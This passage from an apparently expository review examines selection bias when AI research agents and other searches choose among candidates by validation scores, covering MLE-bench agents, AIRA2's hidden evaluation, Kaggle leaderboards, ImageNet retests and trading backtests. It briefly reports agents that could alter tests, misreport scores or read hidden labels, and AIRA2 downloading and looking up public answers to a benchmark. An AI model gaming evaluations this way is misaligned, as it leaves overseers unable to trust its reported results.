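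Changing only the final choice gained 9 to 13 points. For the tree-search and evolutionary agents, this matched searching on the test score from the start, so they lost almost nothing by searching on the validation score. For AIDE and the greedy agent, it closed more than 60 percent of the gap. These two lost the remaining points, at most six or seven, because they used the validation score to decide which scripts to work on and chose the wrong ones. They are more vulnerable to this because they derive each improvement from the incumbent, so they can spend hours building on one overrated script.

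On 22 tasks, a gain of ten percentage points in medal rate is about two more medals. It doesn't measure how much using the proxy reduced accuracy, because a tiny improvement can carry a script over a medal threshold and a large one can fall short of it. On many tasks the choice of script may hardly matter. When Toledo and colleagues later ran the greedy agent with OpenAI's o3 model, it won a medal in at least 95 percent of attempts on five of the 22 tasks and never won one on five others. The software around the agent can matter as much as the final choice of script. AIDE with o1-preview had a published medal rate of 35.2 percent, and it reached 45.9 percent in the environment that Toledo and colleagues built.

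### How luck flatters the oracle

Oracle selection submits the script with the best test score, and that score decides the medal, so the experiment could only have shown a gain or no change in the medal rate. Part of the gain is luck, because the hidden test set is finite and the oracle chooses a script by the same score used to judge it. Selection bias therefore inflates the oracle's result too.

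The earlier example with 100 candidates shows how large this effect can be. The candidate that scored best on 1,000 validation examples was truly 1.6 points better than the average candidate, and on average it would show the same lead on a hidden test. Suppose the hidden test set also has 1,000 examples and an oracle picks the candidate that scores best on it. That candidate scores 4.0 points above average on the test, but its true lead is again only 1.6 points. An experimenter would conclude that using the proxy lowered the score by 2.5 points, although the oracle had not found a better candidate. With 10,000 test examples, the apparent drop would be 1.1 points, of which 0.8 would be real.

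Choosing the final script on one half of the hidden test set and grading it on the other half would remove the luck from the score, but Toledo and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Their 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what any better rule for choosing among the same scripts could have gained on those tests.

Luck matters less when comparing the two conditions that use the test score for the final choice, because it raises the results of both. If anything, it favours the condition that also used the test score to guide the search. The finding that the validation score guided the tree-search and evolutionary agents well is therefore more certain than the estimate of how much was lost in the final choice.

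### Several submissions as a hedge

A searcher who can't see the hidden labels can still submit more than one script. Toledo and colleagues took the k scripts with the best validation scores and counted the best test result among them. Three submissions raised the medal rate by about 10 points, roughly the whole gain from oracle selection. So the script with the best test score, or another good enough for the same medal, must usually have been near the top of the validation ranking. Submitting k randomly chosen scripts helped less, and the difference was larger for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, which Toledo and colleagues interpret as a sign that these agents' scripts were more varied.

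This hedge works in a contest that counts each entrant's best submission. A hospital that has to install one diagnostic model gains nothing from having three unless it has fresh labels to choose among them. If it does, choosing from so few models limits how much luck can affect the result.

### Ninety hours of search

During AIDE's 24 hours, its validation scores kept improving while its medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 hours and ten runs per task, and validation scores kept rising throughout. AIDE's medal rate levelled off again. The tree-search agent's medal rate improved until about hour 50 and then fell. The greedy agent reached a medal rate of about 53 percent, six points above the best 24-hour result, before it also declined.

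The decline resembles the overtuning found in logs of hyperparameter searches, but here it appears in averages over a whole benchmark. Toledo and colleagues call it overfitting, but their experiment does not establish the cause because each script computed its own score. The prompts included instructions to use five-fold cross-validation and keep the evaluation consistent, but nothing enforced them. For repairing crashed scripts, the instruction was to use cross-validation only "if suitable". A script could therefore rank highest because its model was better, because its split was easy, or because its scoring code was wrong.

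### Hidden consistent evaluation

To separate these explanations, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) took the scoring away from the agent in *AIRA2*. Toledo and Hambardzumyan were lead authors on both studies, so this is a follow-up by much the same team, not an independent check. The new agent, also called AIRA2, has eight workers, each with its own graphics processor, that modify and combine scripts from a shared population. It ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in the main experiments.

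The team calls its scoring procedure hidden consistent evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Before the search, the experimenters divide the labelled data at random into 80 percent training data, a 10 percent *search split* and a 10 percent *selection split*. The division is the same for every candidate and every run.
2. The agent sees only the training data with their labels. When it submits a script, a separate program runs the script and scores its predictions on the search split. The agent receives the score, and the search uses it to pick parents.
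3. When time runs out, the program submits the candidate with the best score on the selection split, which has played no part in the search.

The agent receives exact scores, so this procedure has no guarantee like the one for one-bit feedback. It protects against agents that change the test, misreport the result or read the labels from the disk. It can't stop an agent from obtaining labels that are public. On another benchmark, AIRA2 downloaded the answers to a set of finance questions and looked them up.

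Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 for 72 hours on 30 Kaggle tasks, three times each. They measured where each submission would have ranked on the competition's leaderboard, as a percentile from 0 for last place to 100 for first. They also removed parts of the system one at a time. In the version without hidden consistent evaluation, each script again made its own splits and reported its own score. The table gives the mean percentile ranks.

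| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Scripts report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One processor, not eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Every script written from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Single prompts, no interactive debugging | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Going back to self-reported scores lowered performance at 24 hours as much as removing seven of the eight processors did. At 72 hours, it lowered performance more than any other change.

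Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that with self-reported scores, performance peaked early and then declined. The decline was small between 24 and 72 hours, when the percentile rank fell from 56.8 to 56.3 and the medal rate rose from 46.5 to 47.5 percent. Under hidden consistent evaluation, performance kept improving up to 72 hours.

The size of the benefit is slightly uncertain. In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues put it at 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the averages in their results table differ by 15.0 and 19.7. They do not explain the discrepancy, but it may arise from weighting tasks unequally. The medal rates for the self-reporting version are consistent with 101 runs, whereas three runs on each of 30 tasks would make 90. The benefit is clear from either set of figures, since each average has a standard error of about 4 points.

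After 24 hours, the full system had won at least a bronze medal in 57.8 percent of runs and gold in 32.2 percent. The self-reporting version had won at least bronze in 46.5 percent and gold in 30.7 percent. The full system's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from having fewer runs without a medal, since the two versions won gold almost equally often. This would fit with self-reported scores sometimes ruining a search and otherwise doing little harm, but it is only weak evidence because each rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

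### Noise or overfitting

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not overfitting, caused the earlier declines. They use "noise" for scores that are not comparable because one script drew an easy split or contained a scoring bug, and "overfitting" for a search that adapts its scripts to the particular validation examples. Both cause selection bias, but fixing the split and the scoring code is enough to deal with noise, while overfitting requires fresh data or less feedback.

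Their main evidence is a comparison within the same runs. The scoring program evaluated every candidate on both held-out splits, so they could check how the results would have changed if the final candidate had also been selected on the search split. If scripts had adapted to the search split, selecting on it should have given worse results than selecting on a fresh split of the same size. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising even with selection on the search split. The gap between AIRA2 and oracle selection was about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and a little less after 72, whereas growing overfitting would have widened it. Some of those 4 points must also come from luck in the oracle's selection.

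The timing also supports them. Self-reporting runs were already 16.5 points behind after three hours, when the agent had seen relatively few scores. The deficit was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. If it came from overfitting that built up through repeated use of the same examples, it would have started small and grown much more.

But going back to self-reporting changed several things at once: who computed the score, whether all candidates were scored on the same examples, which data decided the final choice, how much compute it took to score each candidate, and how much data each candidate could train on. Five-fold cross-validation trains five models per script, while the external program needs only one, so scripts that scored themselves may have had less time for training larger models. The comparison of the two splits shows that a separate selection split contributed little,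 but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the other changes. Two more versions would help to do that, one in which an external program scores each script on a new random split and one in which the scripts score themselves on a fixed split.

"Noise" is also too broad an explanation, because under the earlier theory ordinary sampling error only flattens a search's progress, while rare but very large errors can reverse it. Lucky splits could explain why AIDE levelled off, but scoring bugs better explain the searches that got worse.

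Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe such a bug in a script for a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The script had to assign probabilities to a win for the first chatbot, a win for the second, and a tie. It stored the correct outcomes as text labels but passed the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function found no matches and, without any warning, returned a log loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were. A search would keep this script as its incumbent to the end, like the broken candidates in the earlier example.

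On balance, the evidence supports the claim that faulty or inconsistent scoring caused most of AIRA2's losses. Although the curves are similar, the evidence is weaker that scoring also caused the declines Toledo and colleagues saw, because AIRA2 used a different language model, mostly harder tasks and a different search method. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also say that true overfitting may become a problem once agents have more computing power.

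An agent can still do well with self-reported scores. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that extracts each script's score from the script's printed output and won medals in 65.3 percent of attempts on MLE-bench within 12 hours. On the 30 tasks used for AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues list MLEvolve at a percentile rank of 64.1 after 24 hours, compared with 56.8 for AIRA2, each using one processor. The two agents differ in too many ways for this comparison to count against external scoring. MLEvolve's tree search gives each script one of only three rewards, depending on whether it fails, runs without improving on its branch, or sets a new best score in its branch. This limits how much a single inflated score can distort the averages that guide the search. Later in a run, however, MLEvolve increasingly picks scripts from a list of the highest scorers, where a faulty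 perfect score would come first.

### Gaps that remain under external scoring

Validation and test scores still differ when a separate program does all the scoring. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as classifying images with few labels or making predictions of reoffending fairer. A shared framework edited the code, ran the validation and hid the test set from the agents. Each agent used GPT-5.4 and had three attempts at each task, with 100 validation runs per attempt. The framework then tested only the version with the best validation score, and only once.

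They measured improvement over a baseline as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores, so a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent counts as 0.10. They counted results below the baseline as zero. For the three tasks with no worst possible score, they used the baseline in its place. The gap is the absolute difference between improvement on the validation data and improvement on the test data.

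| Agent | Mean test improvement | Mean gap | Gap relative to improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 (tree search) | 0.193 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Autoresearch (greedy) | 0.192 | 0.033 | 17% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 | 15% |
| OpenEvolve (evolutionary) | 0.151 | 0.045 | 30% |
| The AI Scientist v1 (separate ideas) | 0.132 | 0.036 | 27% |
| AIRA (tree search of Toledo and colleagues) | 0.132 | 0.040 | 30% |

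These gaps do not by themselves show overfitting, because they are averages of absolute differences. A version that scores three points higher on the test data than on the validation data adds as much to the average as one that scores three points lower, so random error alone would produce a positive average. Across all 324 runs, the size of the gap had no statistically significant correlation with the final test improvement.

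Zou and colleagues divided the tasks, after the fact, into nine on which the agents' changes brought large gains and nine on which gains were scarce. Mean gaps were smaller where gains were scarce (0.007 to 0.023, compared with 0.031 to 0.076), but so were the improvements. On those tasks, Autoresearch, which keeps any change that raises the validation score, improved its test score by a mean of only 0.035, with a gap of 0.023. The AI Scientist v2 improved by 0.067, with a gap of 0.018. When real improvements are rare, a larger share of the changes that raise the validation score will do so by chance, and an agent that accepts every rise will keep them.

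Zou and colleagues also built an agent that starts like Autoresearch but changes its method when progress stalls. If the best validation score has hardly risen in 50 steps, the agent branches out from up to three of its best versions. Tiny gains don't count as progress because they may be noise. The agent's mean test improvement was 0.208, the highest of the seven agents, but this doesn't show whether ignoring tiny gains helped. The framework tested only one version per run, so the experiment also can't show whether an earlier version would have done better on the test.

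### Choosing solver models on fresh problems

A separate selection set made little difference for AIRA2, but it appeared to help in an experiment with a much smaller search set. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite constraint models. A constraint model describes a problem, such as assigning aircraft to flights, through variables and rules, and a general-purpose solver then looks for a solution. Correct models of the same problem can take very different amounts of time to solve, so the goal was a correct model that could be solved faster.

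Each search proposed 100 models. The fitness function was the total solving time on eight training instances (specific cases of the problem, such as one flight schedule). A correct model became the incumbent if it was faster than all correct models before it. At the end, the search timed every incumbent and the original model on eight validation instances and returned the fastest. The hidden test used sixteen further instances. Michailidis and colleagues ran ten versions of the search on eight problems, three times each, for a total of 240 runs.

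For all ten versions, choosing the model on the validation instances gave a better average speedup on the test than keeping the final training incumbent. With validation, the average speedups ranged from 1.55 to 2.26 times. In 144 runs the chosen model was faster than the original on the test, and in 67 runs the search returned the original. In the remaining 29 runs, one in six of those that chose a new model, the chosen model had beaten the original on the validation instances but was no faster on the test.

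The comparison overstates the value of fresh data because only the validation step could fall back on the original model. The alternative always used the final training incumbent. The first correct model in a search became the incumbent even if it was slower than the original, so some final incumbents may have been slower than the original even on the training instances. Comparing the final incumbent with the original on those instances might have captured part of the gain without new data. A cleaner experiment would have given both methods the same fallback.

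Fresh data probably did help, because the training instances were a poor proxy. There were only eight, and solving times can differ by orders of magnitude, so one or two instances can dominate the total. For one problem, covering arrays, the training instances were so easy that the original model typically solved all eight in 24 seconds. New models that did well on them often ran out of time on the larger validation instances. AIRA2's search split was a random tenth of a Kaggle dataset. It would normally contain many more than eight examples, all from the same pool as the selection split, so there should be less error for a second set to correct.

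Michailidis and colleagues also validated only models that had once been the incumbent, so they used the validation instances to choose from a short list rather than from all 100 proposals. In the three-submission experiment, the proxy was likewise good enough to find a few strong scripts, and the difficulty was in choosing among them.

### The price of reserved labels

Hidden consistent evaluation leaves AIRA2 with a fifth less labelled data for training, because its scripts never train on the search and selection splits, even for the final submission. Scripts that score themselves can use every label. AIRA2 still came out 13 to 20 percentile points ahead, so on these tasks reliable scoring mattered more than the lost training data.

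The 13 to 20 points include the benefits of external scoring and fixed splits as well as those of a selection set. They therefore need not contradict Lévesque's study of support vector machines, which measured the value of a selection set alone and found that reserving one did more harm than good. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues looked at the selection split separately, they too found little benefit. A search like theirs could probably return that tenth of the labels to the training data. Or it could keep the split and average the two scores for the final choice, which would roughly halve the sampling variance if the search had not adapted to the search split. They tested neither option. An untouched split can also reveal when the search has started to overfit.

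The disadvantage of hiding labels also depends on the size of the dataset. With 100,000 labels, each split contains 10,000 examples, and an accuracy of 80 percent has a sampling error of 0.4 points. With 2,000 labels, each split contains 200 examples, and the error is 2.8 points, too large to distinguish most competing scripts. Five-fold cross-validation would score each script on all 2,000 examples and reduce the error to about 0.9 points by the naive formula. An external program could run it on fixed folds, though this would take five training runs per script. But every label would appear in the training data of four folds, so an agent that inspects the training data would eventually see them all. A searcher with a small dataset therefore has to choose between getting precise scores and keeping the labels hidden.

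Another way to make up for the training data lost to held-out labels is to retrain the chosen script on all the labels before submitting it, which takes one more training run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not do this, so AIRA2's results may understate what the procedure can achieve. More training data usually help, but no unused labels would be left to check the retrained model before submission. A script might do worse after retraining if its number of training steps or another setting was fixed to suit the smaller dataset.

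## Comparisons with untouched data: competitions, new test sets and trading records

The agent experiments covered a few dozen tasks and at most a few days of search. Searches in competitions and on public benchmarks last much longer, with many people testing models on the same data for months or years. Afterwards, researchers can score those models on data the search never used and compare the new scores with the old.

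If a proxy overrates all candidates equally, their scores drop by the same amount on untouched data, and the search's choice is unaffected. The search picked the wrong candidate only if the candidates rank differently on the untouched data.

### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Kaggle randomly divides a competition's hidden test set into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples are in which part. While the competition runs, they see only their public score, which they can use to improve their next submission. The private score decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

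Accuracy was the metric in 34 of the competitions. Public and private accuracy, averaged over all submissions, usually differed by less than 2 points, and private accuracy was higher about as often as it was lower. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them had a split that was not truly random, another used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 examples.

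An average over all submissions could hide overfitting by the leaders, who may have tuned the most. Roelofs and colleagues therefore looked at the top 10 percent by public accuracy in the four competitions with the most submissions (up to 35,247). In two of them, public and private accuracy were nearly the same. In the third, private accuracy was about a point lower, and in the fourth it was about a point higher. Even the drop may not come from adaptive reuse, because picking submissions by public score itself creates some selection bias.

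Roelofs and colleagues also checked whether the gaps were larger than a random division of each submission's mistakes would produce. In most of these competitions they were, most often among the top 10 percent of submissions and least often among each team's first submission. Adaptive reuse would produce the same order. But the statistical test treats similar submissions as independent, and in a test set of 200,000 examples even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Entrants most likely did adapt to the public data but gained very little by it. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection.

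The study left out changes in rank, because entrants with nearly equal scores swap places through noise alone. It is therefore better evidence about scores than about the choice of a winner. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a clear case of a leader losing rank, in a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson with nearly 2,000 participants. Lubos Motl's team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the public leader came third or fourth on average on a private set, depending on the metric. That set had only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so noise could explain the difference.

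Later work on Kaggle data is consistent with these results. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally rise together over a competition, with considerable variance. *MLE-bench* (2024) still compares its agents with the private leaderboards, because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On Kaggle, the untouched data come from the same pool as the reused data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead collected new data for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers had by then compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure behind each test set as closely as they could, with the same image sources and instructions to the people who checked the labels. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet,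 and tested a wide range of published models on them.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking barely changed. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
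| ImageNet, NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues divide each drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap from tuning on the old test images, a distribution gap because the new images are harder, and sampling error. Sampling error is too small to explain the drops. The other two parts can't be separated for a single model, but comparing models helps. Later models lost less than earlier ones, even though they came after more years of tuning on the old test set. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost more. Each extra point on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

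Slopes above 1 do not prove that newer models handle new images better. A model at 98 percent makes few mistakes, so a harder test lowers its accuracy by fewer points than it would for a model at 88 percent. Recht and colleagues found that a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on the normal curve, fits their data better. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their main results all lose between 0.42 and 0.47 units, as they would if the new images were simply harder for every model. The eight ImageNet models lose between 0.31 and 0.36, and the best model loses the most. For that model, losing 0.36 instead of 0.32 means a little over one point of accuracy. A small amount of overfitting on ImageNet is therefore possible, though sampling error could also produce a difference of this size. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning that inflated every model's score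 equally would not change the slopes.

Most of the ImageNet drop came from how the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues showed each image to at least ten online workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the intended object. When they picked new images whose frequencies matched those of the old ones, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they took only the images with the highest frequencies, it was 2.1 points higher.

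*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching itself introduced a selection bias. Ten workers give a noisy estimate, and most images in the new pool were less clear than ImageNet's, so a new image with a measured frequency of 75 percent probably had a lower true frequency. The score of the winner in a noisy search tends to be too high for the same reason. With 40 workers per image, the frequencies averaged 80.7 percent for the new images and 85.2 percent for the old. After correction for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the initial 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so overfitting can explain only a small part of the drop.

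### Why heavy reuse did little damage

One explanation is that the candidates resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, whereas the figure would have been 62 percent if their mistakes had been unrelated. When models are similar, the chance makeup of a test set mostly raises or lowers their scores together, and these shared shifts do not change their ranking.

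Mania and colleagues also calculated how much similarity strengthens the guarantee for models fixed in advance. Under the standard calculation, a researcher can test about 257,000 such models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and have 95 percent confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. They extend the theory to adaptive reuse, but that version requires similarity among all the models an analyst might have submitted under any series of scores, which nobody can observe.

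Having more classes can also reduce overfitting to a reused test set. Learning that a label is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000. With two classes, the worst-case bias from k adaptive queries on n examples is of order √(k/n). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with m classes it falls to about √(k/(nm)) when k is small. They then deliberately attacked ImageNet, using a good model's predictions to narrow down the likely labels of each image. Their best attack gained about 3 points in 5,000 queries, and few researchers would do anything like it by accident. The number of classes cannot explain the Kaggle results as a whole, because 40 of the 120 competitions used AUC, which compares positive examples with negative ones. Bertran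 and colleagues' explanation, that successful strategies have short descriptions, applies to any number of classes.

These records are reassuring about ordinary use of a large test set, but the conditions differed from those of an automated search. The entrants were people, often using standard libraries, who could not change the scoring code, and on Kaggle they knew that private data would decide the result. Most of the test sets were far larger than the few hundred examples that an agent may hold out from a small dataset. Kaggle also draws its public and private examples from one source, so its records cannot show how well a choice holds up when the data changes.

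### Trading strategies and their backtests

Choices transfer much less well in finance. Traders develop strategies by backtesting, which means simulating them on past prices. A common score is the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its volatility. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared backtests of 888 strategies written by users of Quantopian, an online trading platform, with at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. The more often a user had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest.

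Noise in the later data partly explains the weak correlation. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or 1.4 for six months. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1, they would explain only a third of the variation in six-month results, though that is still far more than 2.5 percent.

By the same formula, the best of 100 worthless strategies backtested on one year of prices will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 by luck alone. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that high simulated performance is easy to reach after trying relatively few configurations. It adds that analysts rarely report how many they tried, so investors cannot correct for the selection.

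If the analyst has kept the results of every configuration, a method by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimates how unreliable the selection was:

1. Cut the history into an even number of consecutive blocks. fynance's *pbo*, a software version of the method, uses 16 by default.
2. Assign half the blocks to a selection set and the other half to a test set. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
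3. For each way, find the configuration that performs best on the selection set and note its rank on the test set.
4. Report how often this winner ranks in the lower half on the test set.

If no configuration has any merit, the answer averages 50 percent, and a much lower figure means that the selection carries real information. But every block comes from the history that the analyst used to design the configurations, so the method misses overfitting during the design. It also cannot show whether the market will change afterwards.

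### EvoQuantLab's permutation check

EvoQuantLab (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) searches automatically for trading rules. Each candidate is a formula that scores shares or cryptocurrencies, so that a portfolio can buy the high scorers and sell the low ones. A language model proposes components for the formulas, and genetic programming (an evolutionary search over formulas) combines them. Each formula's fitness is its worst result over several development periods, minus a penalty for complexity. Later market data are withheld until the search ends.

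After each round of search, the system checks whether the best score could be luck. It repeats the search on scrambled data, in which any real link between the formulas and later returns is broken, and allows each repetition as many trials as the real search had. The scrambling moves whole blocks of time, which preserves short-term patterns within each block. If b of B scrambled searches find a best score at least as high as the real one, then

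probability = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If four of 99 scrambled searches reach the real search's best score, the probability is 5 percent. This method accounts for the number of trials because each scrambled search's score is also the best of many. It requires no formula for the distribution of errors and no estimate of how many independent candidates the search contained.

The repetitions are practical when candidates are formulas that a computer evaluates quickly. For an agent that needs 24 hours to write and train its scripts, 99 repetitions would take 99 days of computing. The check also tests only whether the development data contain a real pattern, so a pattern that has since vanished would still pass. Yang and colleagues do not report the probabilities they obtained, so their results do not show how well the check worked.

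For each of five systems in each market, they ran the formula with the best development score unchanged on the later data. The table shows the information ratio, which here equals the Sharpe ratio, on the development data and on the later data.

| System | Chinese shares | US shares | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoQuantLab | 2.5 → 1.0 | 5.2 → 2.5 | 7.7 → 4.1 |
| RD-Agent-Quant | 2.6 → 1.0 | 6.5 → −0.1 | −4.0 → −0.2 |
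| AlphaAgent | 2.3 → 0.8 | 1.1 → −0.5 | −3.7 → −2.4 |
| QuantaAlpha | 4.1 → −0.1 | 2.6 → 0.8 | −1.7 → −5.0 |
| FactorMiner | 3.1 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 1.4 | −3.7 → 1.0 |

All ten results for shares fell on later data. The highest development scores for Chinese and US shares were each followed by a small loss. The ratios of EvoQuantLab's winners fell by about half in each market but stayed positive. However, of its 36 retained formulas for Chinese shares, the one that scored best in development ranked in the bottom half on later data.

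The later periods are too short to establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that their system suppresses selection bias. They last about three and a half months for shares and ten weeks for cryptocurrency, so the standard errors are about 1.9 and 2.3. EvoQuantLab's average of 2.5 over the three markets has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is probably above zero, but its lead over FactorMiner's 1.0 could easily be due to chance.

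### Frozen choices in materials research

Two studies from 2026 applied the same before-and-after comparison to agents that do scientific machine learning. (The section on case reports covers how well methods found by Anthropic's agents transferred.) In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro improve predictions of ten properties of materials. Four were predicted from the chemical formula alone, and six from the formula and crystal structure. The agent ran seven searches of about 100 attempts each, all scored by five-fold cross-validation. Each search could change only one part of the pipeline: the input features, the model, the numerical representation of the elements, or, for the formula-only tasks, the training data.

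When the searches ended, the researchers froze the best code from each. For each property, they chose the frozen version with the best cross-validation score, or the unmodified baseline if that scored higher. They scored all the alternatives on an outer holdout only after making these choices.

The version chosen by cross-validation was also the best on the holdout for nine of the ten properties, whereas random matching would have averaged 2.3. Of the 75 pairs of alternatives that differed on the holdout, 67 were in the same order as in cross-validation. The one wrong choice was for the energy needed to peel a single layer from a crystal. New features lowered the cross-validation error from 42.9 to 38.8 but raised the holdout error from 25.5 to 26.1. This holdout had only 128 cases, the fewest of any structure task. Averaged over all ten properties, choosing by cross-validation lost 0.23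 percentage points of improvement compared with choosing the best version on the holdout.

This is strong evidence, but only about easy choices. There were only four or five alternatives per property, and on six properties the chosen one cut the baseline's error by at least 12 percent, which is hard to miss. Smaller gains were less reliable. For the structure tasks, the new element representation improved the average cross-validation score by 1.4 percent but made the holdout result 3.0 percent worse. Ning and colleagues also did not score the hundreds of discarded attempts on the holdout, so we cannot tell from the study whether a search passed over better code.

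### Frozen choices in molecular research

Largely the same team found more failures in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 36 drug-related prediction tasks, such as how quickly the liver breaks down a compound. The tasks come from three collections. Separate searches changed the features, the model or the training data, with about 100 trials each on the first collection and about 30 on the others. The team scored the trials on a single validation split, which kept molecules with the same core structure together so that the validation molecules differed from the training ones. The table gives the average percentage improvement over a strong baseline, first on the validation data and then on the test data.

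| Collection | Features | Model | Training data | Best part for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 tasks) | 1.3 → 0.1 | 4.1 → 0.3 | 3.2 → 1.3 | 5.4 → 1.3 |
| MoleculeNet (10 tasks) | 2.0 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 2.3 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Polaris (4 tasks) | 2.8 → −1.4 | 6.6 → 4.2 | 2.2 → −1.9 | 6.6 → 4.2 |

The last column uses the change with the highest validation score for each task. Its test gain was positive in all three collections, so the searches found real improvements. On TDC, though, three quarters of the validation gain disappeared on the test data. The ranking was also wrong there, because model changes scored best on the validation data but changes to the training data helped about four times as much on the test.

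Ning and colleagues attribute the lost model gain on TDC to selection bias, because the search picked the best of 100 trials on a small validation set. They also note that the gap was already present in the first version the search kept, which only partly fits their explanation. Selection bias should grow with the number of trials, whereas a lasting difference between the validation and test molecules would produce a gap from the start.

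On Polaris, they attribute the loss from changing the training data to a shift between datasets. The agent had added measurements from other laboratories' tests, which matched the validation molecules better than the test molecules. This explanation is plausible, but four tasks are too few to be certain of it. Elsewhere, outside data brought some of the largest gains, such as a 17 percent improvement in predicting which compounds one liver enzyme processes.

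The agent also proposed three outside datasets that contained between 64 and 89 percent of the test molecules for the relevant task, but an automatic filter rejected them. Without the filter, the test scores would have risen along with the validation scores, making the comparison between them uninformative.

### Noise, data size and drift

Much of the contrast between these fields comes from differences in λ, the share of score variance that reflects real quality. With 50,000 test images, an ImageNet accuracy near 76 percent has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The models in the retest range from below 40 to above 80 percent, so nearly all the variation is real and λ is close to 1. In trading, if true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, one year of prices gives a λ of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. Four fifths of the winner's apparent lead is then luck, even without adaptive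 reuse.

More data would help in both fields. A benchmark's organisers can label more images, but a trader has to wait for more history. In this example, raising λ to 0.9 would take 36 years of prices, and by then the market would have changed so much that the oldest data might be of little use for predicting the next year. The materials and molecular studies fall between image benchmarks and trading, because their real differences were often large but some of their datasets had only a few hundred examples.

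Drift and other data shifts damage a choice only when they affect the candidates differently. The new ImageNet images were harder for all the models, which had learned from the same training images, so scores fell by 11 to 14 points but the order stayed the same. On Polaris, the added measurements changed what the model had learned, and it went from leading to trailing. Such reversals are most likely when candidates gain their advantage from something specific to the validation data, such as a market pattern from one year or the measuring habits of one laboratory. Random splits hide the problem, as in the earlier examples of grouped and dated data, so the final check needs data from a later period or another source.

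## Experiments on scores that need no labels

All the searches described so far had some correct answers to score against, even if they were few or came from the wrong period. Someone looking for unusual transactions in a new set of records, or training a language model on problems that nobody has solved, may have none. The search then has to use a *label-free signal*, a score that depends only on the data and the candidates' outputs.

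### What the signals assume

Each kind of signal needs an assumption to connect it to correctness.

| Signal | What earns a high score | Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Repeated answers to one question match | Mistakes scatter, while correct attempts coincide | Many attempts make the same mistake |
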